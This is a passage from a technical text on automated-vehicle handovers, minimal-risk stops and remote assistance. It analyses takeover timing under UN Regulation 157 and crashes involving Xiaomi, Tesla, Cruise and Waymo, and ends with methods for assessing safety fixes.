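Under the regulation, a driver who takes hold of the wheel in response to a request gets control only once the car has confirmed from their gaze or head movement that they are attentive. But the driver can also switch the system off without passing that check, by braking while holding the wheel. Step 2 also has a gap, because the car can blank its own screen but not the driver's phone.

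### Why ten seconds is no use for a sudden hazard

At 130 km/h, a car travels 36.1 metres per second. During the ten-second wait, it covers:

36.1 × 10 = 361 m

Stopping from that speed at 4 m/s² takes another:

36.1² / (2 × 4) = 163 m

The car therefore needs 524 metres from the start of the request to a standstill. The regulation requires its sensors to detect obstacles from at least 150 metres away.

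| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Stopping at 4 m/s² | Total | Minimum sensor range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 46 m |
| 80 km/h | 222 m | 62 m | 284 m | 60 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m | 90 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 150 m |

At every speed in the table, the total is more than three times the required range. A manufacturer may fit better sensors than the minimum, but they would have to detect a stopped car half a kilometre ahead for the sequence to work.

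Suppose a car with the minimum range detects a stationary lorry 150 metres away at 130 km/h and only asks the driver to take over. It will reach the lorry in 4.2 seconds, so the escalated warning may come with about 6 metres to go. A driver who takes the average 2.72 seconds will begin braking with 52 metres left. Even braking at 7 m/s², they will hit the lorry at about 87 km/h.

If the car itself brakes at 5 m/s² instead, it needs 130 metres to stop. That leaves 20 metres, or about half a second, for the software to react. The regulation therefore makes the car responsible for stopping behind a stationary vehicle at any speed the system is allowed to run at. The sensor ranges it requires are long enough only if the car brakes without waiting for the driver to take over.

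The request suits events that the car can predict or can keep driving through for a while, such as an exit on the map or worsening rain. Slowing down early would make it suitable for more events. If the car braked gently from 130 to 80 km/h during the ten seconds, the total distance would fall from 524 to 353 metres.

Ten seconds is also the minimum time the regulation requires the car to wait before braking, and the driver can still take over after that. Braking from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 9 seconds, so the car could come to a stop after 19. A driver as slow as the slowest in Eriksson and Stanton's study would then take over after the car had stopped, and whether that is safe depends on where it stopped.

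### Late handovers in China

On 29 March 2025, three people died in a Xiaomi SU7 on an expressway in the Chinese province of Anhui. Roadworks had closed the car's side of the road and diverted traffic to the other side. According to data Xiaomi released three days later, the car was travelling at 116 km/h under a Level 2 system when the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car. The driver took over about one second later, steering and braking, and the car hit a concrete barrier between two and four seconds after the warning. Xiaomi put the final speed at about 97 km/h.

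One second is a fast response compared with those in the research. At 116 km/h, a car covers 32 metres in that second and needs another 74 to stop at 7 m/s². The car was at most 64 metres from the barrier when the warning came if the driver had two seconds, or 129 metres if he or she had four. A crash would have been unavoidable from 64 metres, but an emergency stop might have been possible from 129. The times are too coarse to show which it was, because they are rounded to whole seconds, and they come from a company with an interest in the answer. Relatives also said that the doors would not open as the car burned. Xiaomi said at the time that it could not tell whether this was so, because it had not been able to examine the wreck.

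In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop exaggerating the abilities of their assistance systems in advertisements, and tightened its control of software updates. In September it published a draft mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems. More honest advertising should help drivers stay alert, but even a driver with realistic expectations would have had only seconds to respond once that warning sounded.

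*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a second-by-second account of two earlier crashes in which the driver got no warning. In one, in October 2022, a car using a Level 2 system left the main carriageway for a curved exit ramp without slowing down.

| Seconds before impact | The system | The car and the driver |
|---|---|---|
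| 5 | On | 111 km/h |
| 2.4 | Stops steering | 111 km/h |
| 1.75 | Switches off completely | The car is leaving its lane at 111 km/h |
| 0.75 | Off | The driver brakes and steers at 104 km/h |
| 0 | Off | The car hits the guardrail at 87 km/h |

The driver acted 1.65 seconds after the steering stopped, well below the 2.72-second average, and still hit the guardrail. In the other crash, in December 2022, a driver took control 1.49 seconds before hitting a works vehicle at a construction site. The published distances for that crash can't all be right, because they leave 7 metres to cover in those 1.49 seconds, which would mean an average speed of only 17 km/h.

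Li and colleagues then recreated both kinds of hazard on a test track with two Level 2 cars from different manufacturers. Neither car issued a takeover prompt in any test. On the curves, warnings came 0.47 to 0.79 seconds before the car left its lane, and lane keeping switched off as each warning sounded. On the straight, one car stopped from 60 km/h for a stationary vehicle, while the other failed to recognise it. Neither recognised an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box.

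The missing prompts were not a breach of any guarantee, because these were Level 2 cars. A system that stops steering in a bend without warning the driver is much harder to defend, because even a driver who is watching the road may need a moment to realise that the car has stopped following it.

The study concludes that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds to take over braking and 1.87 to take over steering. Designers should not use either figure. Both include 1.40 seconds, the average time left before a collision when the test drivers stepped in. The drivers had been told to wait until 2 seconds remained if the car gave no sign of trouble. For braking, the study adds 2.72 seconds from the literature. For steering, it adds 0.47 seconds, the amount of warning one of the cars happened to give. The steering figure therefore depends on how late that warning came and does not measure how long a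 person needs. The drivers were also young, experienced and expecting trouble.

### When the driver overrides the automation

A handover can also go wrong when the driver takes control without meaning to, or takes it and does something dangerous.

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, drove straight across a junction where the road ended and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in her front room. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The car's data indicate that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. It was daylight and the road was dry.

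The report does not explain why the driver pressed the pedal. He says he passed out, according to Campbell (2026) in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and NHTSA has opened its own investigation. The local news site Covering Katy reports that Tesla, a party to the NTSB's investigation, had published similar data four days after the crash.

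Condon wrote that the findings suggest the software was not to blame. They are strong evidence against the software having commanded the acceleration, but they leave open whether a car steering itself along a residential street should allow full power towards a junction where it has to turn. After the override, only the driver could control the speed, and he was unconscious if his account is true.

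Two kinds of error can lead to a dangerous override in any partly automated car. Investigators have not attributed the Katy crash to either.

Mode confusion means being wrong about what the automation is doing. A driver may believe the car is still steering when it has stopped, which could easily have happened in the 2.4 seconds before the guardrail crash. A driver may also press the accelerator to speed up, expecting the car to keep braking for obstacles, without realizing that the pedal has overridden the braking. One driver in the Delft interviews kept a foot on the accelerator to cancel sudden braking. This makes sense on a clear motorway but could be dangerous if the car needs to brake.

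Pedal error means pressing the accelerator while intending to brake. The car surges forward, and the driver, still convinced their foot is on the brake, presses harder. This happens in ordinary cars too. Automation could plausibly make it more likely, though this still needs testing. A driver whose feet have been idle for half an hour might press the wrong pedal when they suddenly have to brake.

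### Should the car always obey?

The simplest design does whatever the driver commands. This helps when the driver knows something the software doesn't, such as that a lorry behind won't stop or that the "obstacle" is a plastic bag. It also keeps clear who is responsible.

The two Boeing Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show the danger of machines that overrule people. Calvert and colleagues report that faulty sensors sent bad data to a new automatic control system. The pilots did not know the system was on board and did not manage to intervene. A car that overrides its driver because of a faulty sensor would fail in the same way.

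The argument for questioning the driver is that some commands have almost no sensible explanation. Full power towards the front of a house is one of them. UN Regulation 157 takes a middle course for Level 3 cars:

| What the driver does | How the system must or may respond |
|---|---|
| Brakes harder than the system | Must let the driver slow the car |
| Presses the accelerator | May let the driver speed up, but must still meet the regulation's safety requirements |
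| Turns the wheel | Must give way above a set force and duration, which depend partly on whether the driver is attentive |
| Creates an imminent risk of collision with any of these | May weaken or ignore the input |

Pressing either pedal firmly also starts a takeover request. But if the driver is holding the wheel, overriding the system with the accelerator switches it off, and the protection in the second row no longer applies. The behavior in the last row is allowed but not required, so two approved cars could respond quite differently to the same pedal press.

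For Level 2 systems, the UN rules published on EUR-Lex require that the assistance not harm road safety or the driver's control of the car. These aims are usually compatible, but they conflict when a driver floors the accelerator by mistake, and the manufacturer has to decide which takes priority.

A sensible design would treat the brake and accelerator differently. The car should nearly always obey the brake, because an unnecessary stop is usually less dangerous than an unwanted surge. If the driver suddenly floors the accelerator on a slow street with an obstacle or the end of the road ahead, the car could limit its power, sound an alarm, and wait for the driver to release the pedal and press it again. This would delay a driver in a real emergency by about a second, or 13 metres at 30 mph, but it would give a driver who had confused the pedals a chance to notice and would keep the car from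 gathering speed under an unconscious driver's foot.

This limit would sometimes hold back a driver who was right to accelerate. To set the threshold, a manufacturer would need to know how often people floor the pedal for good reasons and how often the car misjudges what is ahead. The limit should also work when the automation is off, since people confuse the pedals then as well.

### A checklist for judging a handover design

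1. **How far ahead can the car detect each event that leads to a request?** Compare this with the distance it covers during the wait and the stop, at the highest speed the system allows.
2. **Who deals with a hazard that appears closer than that?** At Level 3 the answer has to be the car. If the manufacturer's documents mention the driver here, the design has a control gap.
3. **Which drivers set the time budget?** Ask for the slowest 5 percent instead of the average, measured in real cars with people who were absorbed in something else and didn't know when the request would come.
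4. **What does the car accept as a takeover?** Hands on the wheel are not enough. Try every way of switching the system off, including the brake, and see whether each one checks that the driver is looking at the road.
5. **Does the system keep driving until the driver has control?** Look for any situation in which it stops steering or braking first, especially in a bend.
6. **What helps a driver who has taken over but can't cope?** Emergency braking should stay on, and tests should continue until the car is steady in its lane.
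7. **Can the driver tell what is switched on?** Stop a test drive at random moments and ask who is steering and who would brake. Under Regulation 157, the car may not slip from Level 3 into a lesser form of continuous assistance when the system switches off, which removes one source of confusion.
8. **What happens when the driver floors the accelerator towards an obstacle?** Test this with the automation on and off, and count how often the car blocks an input that was correct.
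9. **Could an investigator reconstruct the handover afterwards?** The recorder that Regulation 157 requires logs requests, overrides and suppressed inputs, but its clock may be wrong by a second either way. For a handover that lasts three seconds, the car should record tenths.

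## Stopping safely and using remote humans when nobody is driving

A Level 3 car that reaches its limits can alert a driver to take over, and UN Regulation 157 gives that driver at least ten seconds to do so. A driverless (Level 4) car may be empty, or carry only a child or someone who has never learned to drive. It has to reach a minimal risk condition on its own, which means detecting that something is wrong, choosing where to stop, and getting there with whatever systems still work.

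Some faults are easy to detect, such as a drop in battery voltage or a computer's failure to send a signal that is due every few milliseconds. Others appear only when two values disagree, such as when the software commands braking of 4 m/s² but the wheel sensors measure 2 m/s². A collision or a lost connection to the car's remote support staff is also a reason to stop.

Where the car stops depends on which parts have failed. The table is for a car travelling at 100 km/h that brakes at 4 m/s², takes ten seconds to cross two lanes, and reaches a lay-by 3 km away at 60 km/h.

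| Where the car stops | Time needed | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its lane | 7 s | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in the lane | Another vehicle hits it from behind |
| On the shoulder | 17 s | Brakes, steering, and a view to the side and rear | It hits something while crossing the lanes |
| At the lay-by | 3 min | Nearly everything | A second fault on the way |

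No option is always best. Stopping in the lane is reasonable on a quiet street at 30 km/h and very dangerous just past the crest of a hill on a motorway. The software should keep reviewing its choice, because a gap in the traffic can close or a second part can fail.

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries in the United States, says that its lorries will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if a request for remote help goes unanswered. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, says its cars can keep driving after losing contact until they find a suitable place to pull over. Both companies are describing what their designs should do, and neither supports its claim with test results.

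### Backups that last until the car has stopped

A car with no driver needs a second way to do everything that the chosen stop requires:

- **Braking:** a second unit that can apply the brakes if the first loses pressure or power.
- **Steering:** a second motor, or a motor with two separate sets of windings, each with its own electronics.
- **Power:** a second battery, isolated so that a short circuit in one supply does not drain the other.
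- **Computing:** a second computer with enough sensors of its own to follow the lane and avoid what is ahead.

The backups can be less capable than the main system. A second computer that can only drive slowly to the shoulder is enough if it works for the full 17 seconds, or for three minutes if the plan is to reach the lay-by.

A backup system helps only if the same event can't disable both it and the main system. Suppose the main steering fails once in 100,000 hours of driving, and the backup has a 1 in 10,000 chance of not working when the car needs it. If the failures are independent, the car loses both once in a billion hours. Now suppose that 1 percent of the main failures come from something that also disables the backup, such as water in a shared connector. The car then loses both about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times as often. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten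 hours a day would have a double failure about once a year instead of once in 91 years.

A backup system can be broken for months without anyone noticing, because the car drives normally on the main one. The car should test every backup before each trip and stay parked if one fails.

### An independent monitor

The main computer is bad at detecting its own errors, because a flaw that distorts its picture of the road will usually distort its check of that picture too. Designers can add a separate monitor, a simpler computer that doesn't plan a route. It checks only whether the main computer is still responding, whether the car is doing what the software commanded, and whether the planned path runs through something that another sensor has detected. If any check fails, the monitor triggers the stop.

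A monitor that takes its data from the main system's list of detected objects is not independent, because if an object is missing from the list, both computers will treat the road as clear. The monitor needs at least one sensor of its own or access to the main system's unprocessed sensor data.

When two computers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Designers usually settle this by choosing the more cautious action, which works as long as they know which action that is. An unnecessary stop on a motorway can cause a crash, and pulling over after a collision can be the most dangerous option even though it seems careful.

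### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

On that evening in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The second car, which belonged to the General Motors (GM) subsidiary Cruise, hit her and stopped briefly, then dragged her underneath it as it moved to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

The detailed account of the crash comes from an investigation that Cruise commissioned, which was published as two reports in one document (Koopman, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote 109 pages, mainly on who at Cruise knew what and whom they told. The engineering consultancy Exponent wrote a partly redacted 86-page analysis of the technical causes. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the law firm's clients include Cruise and GM and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.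 Its account of the company's conduct therefore calls for caution. The engineering findings are mostly unflattering to Cruise, which makes them more credible.

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car could not have predicted the first collision, in which another car hit a woman about one car length ahead. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the Cruise car's sensors detected that collision, but the car had slowed only marginally when it hit her a fraction of a second later.

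The software then made three errors, which Carrier Management (2024) lists from the Exponent report:

1. It lost track of the woman. Her legs were visible to one of the cameras, but the software did not follow them.
2. It misjudged which part of the car had hit her and recorded a side impact.
3. It was wrong about the car's own position. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, so it had no need to pull over.

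Each error made moving look safer than staying put. After a side impact, the person is probably beside or behind the car, and a car in a middle lane should get out of traffic. The car therefore pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with the woman beneath it, at up to 12.4 km/h according to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*.

Under the earlier hazard analysis, pulling over was an unsafe control action of the "wrong" type, and it stemmed from the car's process model. The brakes, steering and power all worked, so a backup set would have carried out the same manoeuvre.

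The recall filing that NHTSA published describes the rule behind the decision. Software called the Collision Detection Subsystem detected a collision and selected the response based on its type. In many cases the car would pull over, and in others it would stay where it was. But a car that has just hit someone needs to locate that person before it moves. A better rule would keep the car still until it has accounted for every person it was tracking before the impact. An independent monitor could enforce this with very little computing by blocking the motor whenever someone has disappeared from view close to the car.

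Cruise filed the recall, which covered 950 vehicles, on 7 November 2023. According to the description NHTSA quotes, the defect could arise after a vehicle hit a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground in the path of the AV". The new software keeps the car stationary when pulling over is not the right response. Cruise had already installed it in its supervised test fleet, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. To check such a fix, a tester would have to place a dummy under, beside and behind the car, and repeat each test with deliberately wrong position data.

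A car that stays put can still block an ambulance or be hit from behind, and if it has stopped with a wheel on someone, a person has to decide how to free them. But these harms usually develop over minutes, which gives a human time to look at the scene, whereas the dragging was over in seconds.

Feedback to the regulator also failed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise reports that one of the department's stated reasons was the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped running all its driverless cars. It later dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24 percent of its workforce.

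### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

A Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica, California, responded differently after the impact. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary findings. At about 8:30 a.m., the empty car was passing a queue of vehicles outside a primary school at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue and ran into the road between it and the large car in front. The Waymo braked, hit her with its front right corner, and stopped in its lane almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

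The car stayed in the lane while a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services. The agent later directed it to the kerb, where it waited for the police. Unlike in San Francisco, a human had the chance to look before the car moved.

This doesn't show that Waymo's software would have passed the San Francisco test. The girl walked away from the car and was probably in plain view of its cameras, whereas the woman was underneath. Waymo also told a US senator in February that its cars are designed to pull over once they detect a collision, whether or not a remote agent has confirmed it. Unless the software first checks where everyone is, this is the rule that failed in San Francisco. The software may well check, and the car's behaviour in Santa Monica suggests it can wait, but an assessor would need to see the condition written down.

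The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Five days after the crash, NHTSA opened a separate evaluation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance, the vehicle still does the driving. In remote driving, a human elsewhere steers and brakes over a data link.

| | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
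|---|---|---|
| Who controls steering and braking | The software | The human |
| What the human sends | An answer, an approval or a suggested path | Continuous commands |
| What a delay of half a second does | Usually little, if the car checks the answer against the current scene | Makes the car hard to control |
| What happens if the link fails | The car carries on or stops by itself | Nobody is driving until a backup stops the car |

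The fullest descriptions of what remote staff can do come from letters that seven companies wrote in early 2026 in reply to questions from US Senator Edward Markey. Most of the companies firmly separate advising a vehicle from driving it. Aurora's staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate its lorries. May Mobility's agents can suggest a driving choice or approve one that the vehicle proposes.

Tesla goes further and, according to its letter, lets its operators take direct control as a last resort, starting from a standstill and driving at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

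The speed caps make sense given the delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the letters, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 4.2 metres at 50 km/h and 1.3 metres at 10 mph (16 km/h). One-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds across companies. Waymo's median was 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines, where about half of its agents work.

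The senator's office treats these differences as a serious risk, which they would be if the agents were driving the cars remotely. In remote assistance, they matter much less than the time a person needs to look at the scene and answer, which Waymo puts at "a matter of seconds". A pedestrian walks about 7 metres in five seconds, so even a correct answer may be out of date when it reaches the car. The car has to check the answer against what its sensors detect now, and the companies say their cars do this.

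Companies also differ in what their agents see. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says its staff see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and can see what the car intends to do. They also monitor the fleet. Waymo's agents don't watch any car continuously. Software assigns each request to the next qualified agent, who answers it, usually within seconds, and returns to the pool. This reduces boredom, an advantage over the job Uber gave its operator in Tempe. But the agent has to make sense of an unfamiliar scene with every request, much as a driver who has been reading does after a takeover request.

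Working conditions could also affect the answers. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, and Tesla's spend about 7.5 hours a shift in the seat. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, which can conflict when a picture is unclear. In 2025 an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found that Waymo's programme followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance. That finding is better evidence about training and procedures than about how often agents are wrong. No company would tell the senator how often its cars ask for help.

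### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers approaching from either direction on such a road to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) sets out what happened next, based on video:

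1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars with human drivers passed the bus on its own side of the road.
3. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

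Nobody was hurt. The findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not explained why the agent gave that answer. The senator's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether delay had made the picture out of date. The agent probably had a licence, because they were in Michigan and the Waymo agents without US licences work in the Philippines. Delay seems unlikely to explain the answer, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove off and a picture a few seconds old should have shown them too.

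The control loop worked until the agent answered. The car detected the bus, could not determine the state of the signals, and took the safe action while it waited. Its process model was incomplete, but the safe action did not require a complete one. The agent's answer then made the process model wrong, and the car acted on it.

For an analyst, the agent's "No" belongs in the table of control actions like any other command, because the car stayed stopped until the agent answered its question. The answer was unsafe because it was wrong for the situation. Waymo calls such answers advice, as in the title of its *Advice, not control* (2026), and the agent didn't touch the steering or the brakes.

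The companies' main safeguard is that the car can reject bad advice from a remote agent. This should work well when the agent suggests a path that runs into a cyclist, because the car can detect the cyclist. It works badly when the car requests help with something it could not determine itself, because it then has no firm evidence for overruling the agent's answer. The senator's office is right that what happened in Austin casts doubt on the companies' general assurance.

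The wording of the question may also have made an error more likely. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and a "No" could answer either. The agent may also have seen cars driving past and concluded that the bus was not loading. This is a guess, but an investigator could test it by showing other agents the same images with the question worded differently.

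Several designs would probably have caught the error:

| Design | What it would have done in Austin | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions: "Is this a school bus?", then "Is a stop arm out?" | Made the agent look for the arm | A few more seconds for each request |
| An answer can prolong a stop for a school bus but never end it | Kept the car waiting until its own sensors showed the arm folded or the bus moving | The car may wait a long time behind a broken-down bus |
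| A second agent must confirm any answer that lets the car pass | Given someone else a chance to see the arm | Twice the work for these requests |
| The car shows the agent its own evidence, such as "red flashing light, 80% likely" | Warned the agent that "No" contradicted the sensors | Agents may start to copy the software |

The second option is the strongest because a wrong "No" can send the car past a child crossing the road, while a wrong "Yes" delays an empty car by a minute. This option also needs no extra staff. If the bus really has broken down, the car could turn round or ask a supervisor.

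A tester can check the safeguard by feeding the car false answers in simulation and counting how many it acts on. The manufacturer also needs to know what happened after each real answer. The car's cameras would have shown the extended stop arm as the car passed it, so software could have detected the conflict with the agent's answer within seconds and alerted both Waymo and the agent.

Austin's school district had reported other Waymo cars passing its buses since the start of the school year, and Waymo had recalled its software a month before this incident. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. The next section discusses that query.

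### When the whole fleet asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer stood still at junctions.

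According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, the first signals failed at about noon, and the cars handled the failures for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the requests began to far exceed their usual number, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that each stop would have to be reviewed to be sure the car needed help.

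The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, gives a harsher account. It reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 were in the area, so it must have counted stops rather than cars. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it has for each remote agent.

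Waymo has published part of that ratio. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars request help and whether they all request it at the same time.

### A staffing example

Take a fleet of 600 cars, each of which stops to ask for help once an hour. That makes 10 requests a minute. If an agent needs half a minute for each one, the average number of busy agents is:

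10 × 0.5 = 5

The company employs eight agents per shift to be safe, and together they can answer 16 requests a minute. If requests come at random, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of less than two seconds. A manager might well conclude from these figures that eight agents are too many.

Then the power fails, and each car meets a signal it wants to confirm after ten minutes of driving. The fleet now makes 60 requests a minute, and the team can answer 16. The queue does not grow for ever, because a stopped car makes no new requests. It grows until the cars still moving generate only 16 requests a minute:

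moving cars = 16 × 10 = 160

The other 440 cars are stopped at junctions. The team frees 16 of them each minute, so each car waits 440 / 16 = 27.5 minutes. Once the team answers, the car drives for ten minutes, reaches another dark signal and joins the queue again.

| | Agents | Cars stopped | Time each car is stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day, one request per car per hour | 8 | About 5 | About half a minute |
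| Power failure, one request per 10 minutes of driving | 8 | 440 | 27.5 minutes |
| The same, with twice the staff | 16 | 280 | Nearly 9 minutes |
| Power failure, one request per 50 minutes of driving | 8 | About 7 | About half a minute |

Doubling the staff still leaves nearly half the fleet stopped. Keeping up with 60 requests a minute would take about 30 agents, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Reducing requests helps far more than adding staff, and Waymo has chosen this approach. It now marks a region as blacked out, so that its cars have more context and ask less often. Waymo describes the confirmation requests as a precaution from its early deployment, when it had fewer cars.

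Waymo also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. In the example, about 170 cars would be stopped after five minutes and 280 after ten, so someone must act on the alert quickly. In the actual event, nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of the service.

However, cars that ask remote agents for confirmation less often lose a check, so a company has to show that they handle junctions with dark traffic signals correctly without it. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence, though Waymo does not say how many of them an agent had confirmed. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the current rulemaking. That claim is hard to accept when an ambulance waited 40 minutes, and the commission can't judge how much spare capacity the remote staff had without knowing the staffing ratio and the longest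 waits.

Remote staff can't help a car that they can't reach. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block rescuers in an earthquake or a fire. A car that loses its connection should clear the junction by itself and wait at the kerb. Waymo and Zoox say that their cars can pull over without a connection. But many cars in San Francisco were still connected and waiting for an answer, so a rule that applies only when the connection is lost might never have taken effect. A time limit would cover both cases. After a minute without an answer, the car would treat the request as refused and look for a place to park.

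A company could rehearse for a surge in requests for help by having every car in a simulated city request it within the same five minutes, with a third of the agents offline, and measuring how many junctions are still blocked ten minutes later. Smart Cities Dive reports a proposal by legal scholars that robotaxi companies take part in cities' emergency simulations, which would also test whether the fire service can reach anyone at the company. In one case during the outage, Waymo took almost an hour to respond to the city.

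### Cars without a steering wheel or pedals

The Waymo cars in San Francisco were converted Jaguars that still had a driver's seat and controls. When two of them were in the way, police or fire crews switched off the automation and moved the cars themselves. Crews can't drive some newer vehicles out of the way. Zoox's robotaxi and Tesla's Cybercab have no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox obtained a federal exemption for its robotaxi in July 2026, because parts of the US safety standards assume a vehicle has controls for a human driver. NHTSA opened an investigation of the Cybercab in September 2026.

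Removing the controls ends any pretence that a passenger is the backup and prevents anyone from taking over by mistake. But the control gap remains, because the software, the remote staff or someone outside the car must now do everything that a person in the driver's seat could have done.

Waymo riders can still call support through the screen or the app. If a trip can't continue, the company tells them to stay seated with their belts on, but they may get out if they think that's better. A car without pedals should offer at least these options, and its doors should open by hand when the power is off.

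The car should also let passengers ask for two kinds of stop. Someone who feels ill wants the car to pull over, while someone who has just heard a scream from under the floor wants it not to move at all. One button can't safely do both. In the San Francisco crash, a "stop" button that started a pull-over would have repeated the software's mistake.

Police and firefighters need to be able to immobilise the car, open it and move it out of the way. Moving it becomes the hardest of these when the car has no steering wheel. Tesla says it can move a car remotely at up to 10 mph to avoid waiting for a first responder or a recovery crew. This is a strong argument for limited remote driving when nobody on the scene can drive the car. But remote driving depends on a working connection and a free operator, and in San Francisco the surge of requests also delayed answers on the emergency services' hotline.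 A car without manual controls therefore also needs a mechanical fallback, such as a brake release and a marked towing point that a fire crew can find in the dark.

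## Judging whether a control gap has been closed

After a crash, a company can change a timer, a braking rule or the question a car sends to a remote agent. An assessor then has to decide whether the change closed the control gap or only prevented a repeat of that crash. The assessor cannot tell by counting the cars that received the update, because an update can install correctly without changing how drivers behave.

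### Four kinds of evidence

An assessor should ask for evidence in this order:

1. A requirement traced to a hazard.
2. Tests of the mechanism, including tests with deliberate faults.
3. Trials with ordinary users.
4. Field data after release.

In the hazard analysis of the hands-free car, requirement R4 covers the burnt-out lamp that prevented the driver-monitoring system from detecting the driver's eyes. It requires an alert after two seconds and a slowdown five seconds later.

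Tracing R4 back to its hazard, a car with no room left to stop, shows that R4 alone is not enough. At 110 km/h, the car covers 214 metres in those seven seconds and needs another 117 to stop at 4 m/s². If the driver ignores the alert, the car will still hit a stopped vehicle that was 300 metres away when the lamp failed, even if R4 works perfectly. R4 deals with the lamp, but closing the gap also requires the car to brake for stopped vehicles by itself.

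The next step is fault injection, in which testers cause a fault on purpose and watch what the car does. They might cut the lamp's power, freeze the camera's picture or delay its messages by half a second. They should also feed the software a false but plausible reading, such as one showing the driver's eyes fixed on the road, because such a fault triggers no error code. For each fault, they record how long the car took to detect it, what the car did, and whether it reached a safe state in time. They also need to repeat the drives without faults, because a car that sounds its alarm constantly would pass every fault test.

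The worst moment to lose a sensor is usually in a bend or at top speed, so that is when testers should inject the fault. They can't try every combination of fault and driving condition, but the loss scenarios help them choose which to test. The tests, like the scenarios, cover only faults that somebody thought of.

Trials with users should involve people who own such cars, not the company's engineers or test drivers. They should last several weeks, because complacency grows with experience. Cameras can record where people look on public roads, but staging a real danger there would be unethical. The company should test surprises on a closed track, for example with a foam car that appears when the vehicle in front pulls aside. A second group should drive with the old software, and the company should set the pass mark before it sees the results. Even a clean result from a small trial proves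 little, because if 30 drivers all respond in time, up to about 10 percent of drivers overall could still fail to.

Field data come last because the public bears the risk while the company collects them. But only field data can show whether drivers find a way around the alerts after a few months of use.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

A safety case brings this evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. It starts with a claim, such as "the car will not hit stopped vehicles", and divides it into smaller claims until a test, an analysis or a record supports each one. A reader can see what supports each claim and what the company has assumed without evidence.

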